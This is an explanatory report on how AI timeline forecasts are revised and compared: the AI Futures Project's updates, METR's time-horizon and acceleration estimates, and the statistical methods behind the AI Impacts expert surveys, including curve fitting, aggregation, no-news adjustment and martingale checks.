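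Methods that use different data can still depend on the same forecaster's judgement. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast the automation of coding in three ways: from the time horizon, from AI companies' revenue, and from coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the companies' software engineers. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident, but he had chosen the parameters for all three. The post acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters. Lifland did look at the results of a simplified uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

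An average of many metrics can also hide the one that matters most. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual progress with the numbers in the *AI 2027* scenario and concluded that the measured quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. When they averaged individual predictions instead of categories of prediction, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, pointed out that the 65% mostly reflected metrics such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, while uplift was at only 17% of its predicted level. A forecast of automated research depends more directly on uplift than on data centre construction. Part of the uplift shortfall, though, arose because the forecasters later lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario.

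### From the metric to the milestone

Even with a perfect measurement of the time horizon, forecasters wouldn't know which horizon corresponds to a milestone. A horizon of 3.1 hours has to double 5.8 times if AI systems can automate software engineering once they manage tasks of one working month (about 167 hours), and 12.7 times if they need to manage ten-year projects. At four months per doubling, that would take about two years in the first case and more than four in the second. Lifland and colleagues call this uncertainty one of the method's main weaknesses, and say it isn't clear that any finite horizon would be enough.

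The type of task matters at least as much. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons seem to be only a third to a half as long as on METR's suite. A model with a 12-hour horizon on that suite would then have a horizon of about 240 hours on easily checked tasks and four to six hours on a company's ordinary work. Forecasts for a milestone that consists of easily checked work should therefore use a very different horizon from forecasts for the automation of a whole occupation.

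Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. He uses data from inside OpenAI, where the length of task that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, multiplying METR's horizon by a fixed discount won't correct the forecast, because the discount has to grow. Redwood Research, however, found no rapid growth in its own estimate of the gap between METR's suite and company tasks. A few months of data from one company can't settle whether the gap is widening, since the mix of work that staff give to AI also changes as the models improve.

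### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Readers of the AI Futures Project's updates can separate new data from changes to the model or the milestone. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and one of the two methods in its *Timelines Forecast* extrapolated METR's time horizon to a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The model gave December 2028 for that milestone, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for anything the model had missed.

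| Update | Forecast | New data | Changes to the model, milestone or assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full coding automation 3–5 years later in the new model | Few new readings behind the shift | Smaller speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Results for three new models | METR's new suite; Kokotajlo lowers the required horizon |
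| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Staff surveys and company revenue | Two new forecasting methods; dates now assume no deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: Lifland from about 2030 to 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Different headline milestone; several new extrapolations |

The December revision came mostly from changes to the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the later dates in significant part to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The milestone, an "automated coder", also became slightly easier to reach. It is an AI that a leading company would keep over its entire human software staff if it had to choose between them for its coding work. An easier milestone should arrive earlier, so the outlook changed, if anything, by more than the dates did. However, the three to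 five years is the difference between two versions of a model, and the forecasters' own medians could move by less. One forecaster told a reader that AI Futures Project colleagues preferred different settings and that his own date had moved from about 2027 to 2029.

Both the data and the forecasters' judgements changed in April. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, METR's new suite, and a shorter estimated doubling time, down from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

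A calculation that assumes a constant doubling time shows roughly how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. It starts from that April's 1.5-hour horizon and uses 2,000 working hours per year.

| Required horizon | Wait at 5.5 months per doubling | Wait at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 66 months | 48 months |
| One year | 57 months | 42 months |

Together, the two changes shorten the wait by 24 months. The shorter doubling time accounts for 18 of those months if it is applied first and 15 if it is applied second, and the lower requirement accounts for the other 6 or 9. No split is uniquely correct, but the requirement explains at most a little over a third of the change. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by about 18 months, less than in this calculation, because the project's model lets the doublings speed up. The post mentions no cut in Lifland's required horizon,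 yet his median moved at least as far, which also suggests that the faster trend explains most of the change.

Kokotajlo may have double-counted Opus 4.6, which was a data point in the faster trend and also the reason for lowering the requirement. Using it twice could be justified if he learned something from working with the model that its time horizon didn't capture, such as how little supervision it needed. If he was impressed by the same long tasks that METR had measured, he should have counted them only once.

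The August update changed the method while the dates hardly moved. Lifland and colleagues now preferred coding uplift, because they had a clearer idea of the uplift that would correspond to an automated coder. If AI makes engineers U times as fast, they assume that U − 1 grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which gives 21 months, or about May 2028. The result is sensitive to the current uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because the METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 probably missed the people who gain most from AI. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 adds almost a year. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months,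 a doubling of U − 1 about every two months, which would shorten the forecast. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to other researchers.

The August post also specified that the dates would from then on assume AI developers go as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the forecasters hadn't agreed on whether to allow for a deliberate slowdown, and some had assumed there would be none. The new condition alone should make the date earlier for anyone who had allowed for a slowdown.

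### The November surprise

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even their fastest model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

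All the forecasters on the post now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, again assuming no deliberate slowdown. They defined this roughly as an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. April's headline milestone was different, an automated coder, so the 2027 date needs a label if it appears on the same chart as mid-2028 and mid-2030.

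Lifland and colleagues updated their model by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. This application of Bayes' rule gave a median of February 2027. They then also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, which constrained the growth rate as well as the level. The median moved later because the remaining futures showed slower growth between May and November than most of the first set.

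A model that gave such a low probability to what happened may itself be wrong. If the forecasters had started with a 10% chance that the model was badly mistaken, and a better model would have given the November reading a 30% chance, Bayes' rule would raise the probability of a bad mistake to about 45%. Filtering the model's simulations would then be of limited use, because they would all share the mistake. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the error without reaching a firm conclusion, and added simpler extrapolations that didn't depend on the full model. Most of these gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

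The METR estimate also has weaknesses. A filter set at exactly 1.7 treats it as precise, but at the low end of METR's range the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.24. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index behind the estimate covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Progress could also be faster than the index suggests if AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check.

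The extrapolations aren't independent either, since several use figures from Anthropic. One extends staff estimates of their productivity. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), by October employees using the company's best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and a company doesn't speed up by the same factor as its individual employees. Lifland and colleagues also warn that such reports may be too optimistic.

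Some of the news had been public for six weeks. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up. Readers who believed the company should have revised their forecasts then and moved only a little in November, while those who distrusted it had more to learn from METR's confirmation. The measured growth of the benchmark index also rose from 1.7 to 1.9 times its earlier rate once METR included unreleased models. That difference comes from better access, so an organiser who plots both figures as successive readings would show an acceleration that may not have happened.

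People who accept the same estimate can still give different dates. In a second post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agreed with the direction of the AI Futures Project's update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

### Greenblatt and Cotra

In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, moved his forecasts somewhat later. He had thought a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning might produce a large jump that year, but the jump hadn't come. GPT-5 was better than its predecessors, so a forecaster who only asked whether AI had improved would have moved the date earlier. Greenblatt compared the result with what he would have expected if the milestone were very near, as the expert in the first example does when no high score appears.

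By 2026, the evidence pointed towards faster progress. Redwood Research's post on easily checked tasks attributes its writer's change in forecast to a specific error. The writer, Greenblatt, had expected horizons on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, but they were around 20 times as long. According to thezvi, he had also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic. Forecasters who state the number they expect beforehand can later see which belief was wrong.

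Forecasts can also change because a forecaster reconsiders. In a comment on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster first placed his date for the strongest coding milestone near Kokotajlo's. After looking at his numbers more closely, he moved the date about two years later, close to Lifland's, and remarked that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Surveys of him before and after would have recorded a two-year revision, although no new data had arrived.

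Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, estimated how much computing power AGI would need and when developers could afford it, and put AGI in the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her estimate to 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson revised the calculation to include AI's contribution to its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. This revision changed the model and did not require new measurements of AI progress.

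Cotra's revision in early 2026 was to a forecast of the metric itself. In January, by then at METR, she published forecasts of what AI would achieve by the end of the year. Within two months she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative, after METR had measured a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That revision doesn't by itself show how far her date for AGI should move. To find that out, an organiser would have had to ask her in January what AGI date she would give if the horizon reached 12 hours by March.

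## Building the curves and comparing two rounds

Readers can see directly when a single forecaster like Cotra changes a published number, but an analyst has to calculate the overall forecast from a survey of a thousand researchers. Each respondent supplies only a few points, so the analyst fits a curve for each person, combines the curves, and then measures how far the combined curve has moved since the last round. Some of the analyst's choices barely affect the result, but others can move a date by decades.

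### From three answers to one person's curve

In the 2023 round of the ESPAI, the median answers to the fixed-probabilities question about HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. To estimate the chance within 30 years, an analyst has to interpolate between these answers. Comparing fixed-years answers from two rounds also requires interpolation, because the question counts years from the survey and so refers to different calendar dates in each round. Analysts also need full curves to combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers.

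AI Impacts fills the gaps with a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, k and θ:

F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)] × ∫₀ᵗ uᵏ⁻¹ e^(−u/θ) du

Here t is the number of years since the survey, k sets the shape of the curve, and θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. Software finds the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the respondent's three points. For someone who gave the median answers above, k = 1.5 and θ = 17 years fit well. The curve passes through 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 years and 88% at 50 years, and it gives the missing value, a 68% chance within 30 years.

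Other answers fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points but usually not three. Suppose the same person had given 200 years instead of 50 for the 90% chance. A gamma curve through the first two points would reach 90% after about 53 years and nearly 100% by year 200, when the respondent gave only a 90% chance that HLMI would have arrived.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found many cases where the curve couldn't match all three of a respondent's points. The software then tended to match two of them closely and ignore the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

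He traces the problem to the measure of closeness, which was the squared difference between probabilities. By that measure, replacing a respondent's 90% with 80% is about as bad as replacing it with 99.98%, since both are off by 10 percentage points. But 80% only doubles the chance that the milestone hasn't arrived, while 99.98% cuts it from one in ten to one in five thousand. Adamczewski recommends the log loss instead. If p is the respondent's probability and q is the curve's, it is

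−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

This is lowest when q equals p. Measured from that minimum, the error at 99.98% is about 14 times the error at 80%, so the software no longer sacrifices accuracy at the end points.

Adamczewski also tried curves he had designed to pass through all three points exactly. Neither these curves nor the log loss made much difference to the combined forecast. He doesn't fully understand why, but suggests that most of the gamma fits were already acceptable. This helps other analysts, because his curves are proprietary and his code gets them from a paid service, although he published saved copies of the fits so that others can reproduce his results. An organiser can keep using the gamma for the headline forecast, but it isn't a reliable guide to what an individual respondent thinks about distant dates.

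### Combining the curves

Each respondent's curve gives a probability for any given date, and the analyst has to combine hundreds of these into one. The obvious choices are the mean and the median. Some forecasting researchers prefer the geometric mean of odds. The analyst calculates it by converting each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplying the n respondents' odds together, taking the nth root, and converting the result back into a probability.

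Suppose three people estimate the probability that a milestone will arrive by 2040. One says 10%, another says 60%, and the third is a sceptic whose answer varies in the table below.

| Sceptic's answer | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.7% | 10% | 10.6% |
| 0.1% | 23.4% | 10% | 5.2% |
| 0% | 23.3% | 10% | 0% |

If a sceptic answers 0.1% instead of 1%, a tenfold drop, the mean hardly changes but the geometric mean of odds halves. This sensitivity is an advantage if the sceptic has good reasons for the lower number, and a drawback if they typed an extra zero by mistake. In a repeated survey, one person's change of mind or typing error could look like a large change in the group's opinion.

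A single answer of 0% also makes the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever everyone else answers. Adamczewski therefore couldn't apply it directly to the ESPAI, where many people answered 0% or 100% and many fitted curves come so close to those values that a computer rounds to them. It worked once he raised all very low probabilities to some minimum and lowered all very high ones to match, but the result depended heavily on the minimum. With limits of roughly 10% and 90%, it came close to the ordinary mean. In effect, the survey's usual method treats a 1% forecast much like a 10% one. He finds this excessive, and it is odd for a survey that asks half its respondents for the dates at which they would give 10% and 90%.

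An analyst could also combine the years at which respondents reach 50%, instead of combining their probabilities. The mean works badly for this because nothing limits how large an answer can be. In 2023, the mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. The median avoids this problem and gives the same group curve whether the analyst takes it across probabilities or across years.

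### Which choices changed the 2023 result

Grace and colleagues combined the fitted curves by taking the mean probability for each year, while Adamczewski used the median. He also merged the HLMI and FAOL answers into one equally weighted forecast because he regards the two questions as different wordings of the same question.

| Milestone | Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
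| HLMI | Gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined | Flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The shift in the median year from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from including FAOL. When Adamczewski kept the two milestones separate, his method and the old one gave very similar median years. Switching from the mean to the median matters more at the ends of the curve. For early dates, a few respondents with high probabilities pull the mean above the median, and for late dates, a few with low probabilities pull it below. A curve made from medians therefore starts rising later, but rises more steeply and reaches high probabilities sooner. This is why the combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, seven years before the HLMI forecast in the first row, even though half its weight comes from the much later FAOL answers.

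The median produces a steeper curve than the mean, so if an organiser switched from the mean to the median between rounds, readers could mistake the change for a growing consensus. Adamczewski doesn't claim the median is more accurate, and says he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. Continuity is therefore a good reason to keep the mean and publish the median next to it for every round.

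Merging HLMI and FAOL is harder to justify in a repeated survey. Adamczewski argues that most people will remember only one headline number, and that separate results let writers choose the one they like. Of seven articles he found that cited a date from the 2023 round, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. But the merged date of 2073 is far from both groups' answers, and a merged series would have hidden the fact that the two forecasts moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022. Publishing both dates in the same sentence would deal with selective quotation while keeping the separate trends visible.

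Adamczewski is most confident about showing how much the respondents disagree, a change that doesn't affect the group's curve. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, but a quarter of the respondents' curves were below 1% for that date and a quarter were above 60%. Earlier charts showed a few dozen randomly chosen individual curves and a narrow band around the mean. The band is a 95% confidence interval for the mean, so it shows how far the mean might have moved if AI Impacts had reached different people. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart, but a casual reader could easily mistake the narrow band for the range of expert opinion.

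His rerun also suggests how closely these dates can be reproduced. With what his table describes as the earlier settings, the median year for FAOL is 2110, while Grace and colleagues had reported 2116. The original analysis was a set of files that had to be run by hand in an undocumented order. A difference of a few years between two rounds' FAOL dates therefore isn't worth interpreting unless the same code produced both dates.

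### Respondents who think it may never happen

A gamma curve always rises toward 100%, so the ESPAI's method can't represent a respondent who thinks that a milestone may never arrive. Some of these respondents probably enter an enormous number of years instead. In 2023 the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Others, given the fixed-years form, answer 0% for every date. At least 15% of respondents given that form put the chance of FAOL within 50 years at zero, and that answer doesn't show whether they expect it in 2200 or never. The software still fits a rising curve to these answers, so dates such as 2843 for an 80% chance of FAOL probably depend as much on the parts of the curves that the software filled in as on what respondents believe.

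LEAP avoids the problem by asking separately whether AGI will arrive before 2100 and when it will if it does. If p is the probability of arrival before 2100 and G(t) is the conditional curve, the unconditional forecast is

F(t) = p × G(t)

The Forecasting Research Institute's published medians are 80% for p and 2050 for the year G reaches 50%, so F is about 40% in 2050. F reaches 50% when G reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, in the late 2050s. If p were below 50%, the forecast would have no median year before 2100.

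How far this is from the panel's actual forecast depends on whether the panelists who doubt AGI will arrive also expect it later if it does. Suppose three experts give AGI a 100%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does arrive, they give a 90%, 50% and 20% chance, respectively, that it will be by 2050. Their unconditional probabilities for 2050 are then 90%, 40% and 8%, with a mean of 46%. If the first and third experts swap their conditional answers, so that the most doubtful expert expects the earliest date, the unconditional probabilities become 20%, 40% and 36%, with a mean of 32%. The published medians would be the same in both cases. The institute has each panelist's answers to both questions, so it could multiply each person's two answers and publish the resulting curve.

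It should do this before comparing its next AGI forecast with this one, because a conditional median can move in a misleading direction. Suppose that panelists who had ruled out AGI this century come to expect it in the 2080s, raising the overall probability from 80% to 90%, while the forecasts for earlier dates stay the same. The chance of AGI by 2050 is still about 40%, but that is now only 44% of the overall probability, so the conditional median moves from 2050 to about 2054. Reporting only the median would make it look as if experts had pushed AGI back by four years, even though they had become more confident that it was coming.

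### Where the old curve should be by now

With a curve for each round, the obvious next step is to subtract one from the other. But part of the old curve describes years that have since passed without the milestone, so the analyst should first apply the no-news revision, dropping the probability for those years and rescaling the rest. If F is the old curve and s is the date of the new round, the forecast for a later date t should become

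F*(t) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

If the old curve gave a milestone a 9% chance of happening by now and a 50% chance by 2042, and respondents have since learned only that it hasn't happened, their new forecast for 2042 should be (50 − 9) / (100 − 9), or about 45%.

By the same formula, the median should move to the date when the old curve reached (1 + F(s)) / 2, which is 54.5% in this example. That date is a year or two after the old median if the curve is steep, but it could be ten years later if the curve is flat.

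In a survey, the analyst should revise each person's curve separately and then combine them. Suppose one respondent had given 50% by now and 90% by 2042, and another had given 0% and 10%. The first should now say 80% for 2042 and the second should still say 10%, so their mean is 45%. Applying the formula to their combined curve (25% by now and 50% by 2042) gives only 33%. Revising the combined curve gives less weight to the person whose early forecast went badly. That might be a sensible way to make a forecast, but each ESPAI round counts everyone equally. The two calculations give similar results if nobody put much probability on the period between the rounds. Some ESPAI respondents did. In 2023, at least 15% of those who answered the fixed-years form gave HLMI a 50% chance or more within ten years.

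### Measuring how far the curve has moved

A change in the median year shows how one point on the curve moved, but the rest of the curve may have moved differently. In the example below, the second round is in 2027. For simplicity, the no-news column applies the formula to the group's curve.

| By | First round | First round after no-news revision | Second round | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
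| 2027 | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 2035 | 30% | 23% | 33% | +10 points |
| 2042 | 50% | 45% | 50% | +5 points |
| 2060 | 75% | 73% | 68% | −5 points |
| 2100 | 90% | 89% | 84% | −5 points |

Both rounds have a median year of 2042, but after the no-news revision, the group has raised its probability for 2035 by ten points and lowered its probability for 2060 by five. A newspaper that reported only the median would miss both changes, and someone planning for the next decade needs the 2035 figure. Probabilities at fixed dates are the easiest comparison to explain. They are also the safest for a survey that uses the mean, because an analyst can split the change exactly into the part caused by respondents changing their minds and the part caused by changes in who responded.

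The analyst can also compare the dates at which the curves reach a given probability. If the curves run straight between the dates in the table, the 25% date has moved from about 2036 to 2033 and the median from 2045 to 2042, while the 75% date has moved later, from 2066 to about 2077. The middle half of the probability now spans 44 years, up from 30 after the no-news revision. The organiser should also report the average width of the individual curves, to separate each expert's uncertainty from disagreement among the experts.

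The area between the two curves summarises the whole difference in one number:

area = ∫ |F_new(t) − F*(t)| dt

The area between the curves is measured in years, because probability has no unit and time is in years. If one curve lies to the left of the other throughout, the area is the average number of years by which the arrival date has moved. In the example, the area up to 2100 is about 3.3 years. The calculation needs an end date because small differences in the distant future would otherwise dominate the result, and that part of each curve depends more on the fitting method than on the survey answers.

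Without the absolute value signs, gains and losses cancel, and the example gives about −1 year. The group now expects about one year less with the milestone in place before 2100 than the revised first-round forecast implied, even though its median has moved three years earlier. An organiser who publishes the area should give both the total and the net area, since a large total with a small net change means the curve has changed shape more than it has moved.

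Each of these figures needs a margin of error, and the bootstrap can provide one without assuming how the answers are distributed. For a panel of 300 people who answered both rounds, a computer draws 300 names at random from the list, allowing repeats and keeping each person's two curves together. It then revises the old curves, combines the curves within each round and calculates the differences. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For a repeated cross-section, it draws from each round separately.

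The bootstrap has to resample respondents rather than single answers, because one respondent's three points come from the same beliefs and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. The interval should also be for the difference between the rounds, because two separate 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when that difference is statistically significant. A bootstrap doesn't account for errors caused by people declining to answer or by a badly worded question, and those errors don't shrink as the sample grows.

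### What the HLMI dates show

The median year for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 or 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The 2059 figure comes from the first announcement of the 2022 results, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), which was labelled preliminary, and the 2060 figure comes from Grace and colleagues. Rounding or a rerun of the analysis could explain the difference. The median therefore fell by 12 or 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

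Portfolio summarizes the series as a fall in the expected wait for HLMI from 45 years to 18 over eight years. The passage of time accounts for eight years of that 27-year drop, so the forecast date itself moved 19 years earlier. But the date should have moved later as the years passed without HLMI, so researchers changed their minds by more than 19 years.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how far the median should have moved in each interval without news. Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis of the 2016 answers gave HLMI a 38% chance by 2050. If that probability is spread evenly, about 7% falls in the six years before the next round, so the median should have moved two or three years later. The 2023 curve gave 10% by 2027, which puts 3% or 4% in the 14 months before the next round. Without news, the new median should then be the date at which the 2023 curve reached about 52%, between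 2048 and 2051.

| Rounds | Published median years | Old median after no-news revision | Shift beyond no news | Rough sampling margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 2061 to 2059 or 2060 | 2063 or 2064 | 3–5 years earlier | ± 4 years |
| 2022 to 2023 | 2059 or 2060 to 2047 | Less than a year later | 12–14 years earlier | ± 3 years |
| 2023 to 2024 | 2047 to 2042 | 2048–2051 | 6–9 years earlier | ± 2–3 years |

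These shifts are calculated from the group's curve. Revising each person's curve first would usually bring them closer to the published changes of one or two, 12 or 13, and five years. The margins assume that individual probabilities have a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points, as the spread of the 2023 answers suggests, and that the same share of respondents got the HLMI question in 2024 as in 2023. The margins may be slightly too small, because when Grace and colleagues tested the change from 2022 to 2023 among the fixed-probabilities respondents alone, their interval extended about five years either way.

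The change between 2016 and 2022 could therefore be sampling noise, even with the no-news revision in its favour. The drop between 2022 and 2023 is far too large for that. The latest change is also probably more than noise, but it is close enough to the margin that a proper bootstrap on the individual answers would be worth having. The 2024 round was also much smaller than the 2023 one, so its median is less precise. (The AI Impacts website nevertheless calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.)

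The method of aggregation can't explain much of the fall to 2047, because the 2022 and 2023 medians that Grace and colleagues compared both came from gamma curves and the mean. It is less clear whether the method changed for the 2024 round, because Portfolio gives that round's date of 2042 without the settings behind it. AI Impacts (2024) published Adamczewski's reanalysis in December, the month in which researchers were answering the new round, and he wrote that AI Impacts planned to use his code for later rounds. That code can run either the old settings or his own. Judging by the 2023 answers, a switch to the median would hardly have affected the year at 50%. It would have affected the dates for 20% and 80%, so those are comparable between rounds only if the same method produced them.

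After these allowances, there is still a large shift towards earlier dates, mostly between 2022 and 2023, with some afterwards. Changes in who answered might explain a few more years of the shift, but not most of it. The median year for FAOL also moved earlier in both intervals, which makes it less likely that the wording of the HLMI question produced the trend.

### Old answers in a new report

AI Impacts published the answers behind the 2042 forecast in September 2026, 21 months after they were collected. Portfolio and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* both note the delay. AlexChalk (2025) had started a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, to find newer surveys. Grace replied there in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon", but they were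 not published for another 14 months.

In the meantime, people who needed a current figure used an older one. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described 2047 as the result of the most recent large expert survey, although researchers had given that answer in October 2023 and AI Impacts had held a newer one for over a year. The five-year difference matters in a review meant to inform policy.

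The delay also means that the 2042 forecast was already out of date when it was published. The passage of time alone should have moved it to about 2043 or 2044 by September 2026. News about AI since December 2024 has probably moved it earlier by more than that, but the survey can't show by how much.

Charts of AI timelines should order surveys by when respondents answered, not by publication date. LEAP's panelists gave their AGI forecasts in April and May 2026, more than a year after the ESPAI's respondents answered, but the institute published LEAP's forecasts first. A chart ordered by publication date would put LEAP's conditional median of 2050 before the ESPAI's 2042, as if experts had moved their forecasts eight years earlier over the summer. The two surveys already differ in their respondents and questions, and this order would also put the older forecast last.

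The delay does little harm to comparisons with future rounds, because the 2024 answers still record what researchers thought before they saw any of the models of 2025 and 2026. Those answers can serve as a baseline for the next round, provided that AI Impacts releases the individual answers and analyses both rounds with the same code.

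## Testing whether the revisions are reasonable

An analyst may also want to know whether a forecast should have moved as far as it did. Nobody can yet compare forecasts for a milestone decades away with the outcome, but a series of forecasts can break the rules of probability before the outcome is known, for example by swinging back and forth too much or by drifting in a predictable direction.

### Why a good forecast shouldn't drift on average

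Suppose an expert gives HLMI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 but feels sure of saying 40% next year. The expert must expect to learn something that justifies 40%, so they should say 40% now. More generally, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the expert might hold later, weighted by how likely the expert thinks each one is:

p(now) = E[p(later)]

Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. Its average revision is zero, but rises and falls need not be equally likely. The researcher from the earlier example gave the milestone a 10% chance by 2030 and a 37% chance by 2040. If it arrives by 2030, the 2040 probability rises to 100%. If it doesn't, and there is no other news, the 2040 probability falls to 30%. The average is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 30% = 37%, which equals the original forecast, even though the forecast has a 90% chance of falling.

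Survey organisers stop asking about a milestone once it arrives, so they never record the jumps to 100%. The revisions they do record should therefore average slightly below zero, even for a panel of perfect forecasters. Applying the no-news revision to the old forecast before comparing it with the new one corrects for this.

The martingale property applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as arrival by the end of 2040. Probabilities of arrival "within ten years" and median arrival years can both drift, so a median that moves later in round after round isn't by itself evidence of a mistake.

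### Predictable revisions about AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses these rules in a May 2023 essay on predictable updating about AI risk. In one of his examples, a person about to open the newspaper is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election. This person will almost certainly become more confident, but only by one percentage point, and there is a small chance that their confidence will fall by 99 points.

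People should usually expect new evidence to support what they already think is true. A sceptic who gives a milestone a low probability should therefore expect that probability to fall over time, and repeated rises may mean the revisions are unreasonable. But people can sometimes expect to become more worried about something they think probably won't happen. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace of AI Impacts with an example in which you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign a mile ahead will tell you so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign, which would raise that risk to 10%.

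A timeline forecaster can be in the same position. They might think that AI investment will probably continue, and that the milestone can arrive by 2040 only if it does. Each year of continued investment then raises their probability that the milestone will arrive by 2040, as they expected it would.

Such rises are limited, however. Because the average of an expert's possible future forecasts must equal the current forecast, a probability has at most a one-in-two chance of ever doubling and a one-in-ten chance of growing tenfold. An expert who gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2035 should see at least a 50% chance of never raising that forecast to 20% before then. In the boat example, a passenger who sees no sign but raises their estimate from 8% to 50% must have learned something else or misjudged the risk earlier.

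Carlsmith thinks he made the second mistake himself. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together, these implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% once such systems existed. When he imagined facing them, he expected to be far more frightened than that figure suggested, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He had expected advanced AI but hadn't taken it seriously enough when he chose the 5% estimate.

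Researchers who moved their HLMI dates much earlier after ChatGPT may have made the same mistake, or they may have been surprised by how good it was. We can't tell which from their HLMI dates alone. Carlsmith also warns against defending an old number to stay consistent, since someone who finds that an estimate was badly wrong should correct it at once. A revision can therefore be an improvement even when it shows that the earlier forecast was poor.

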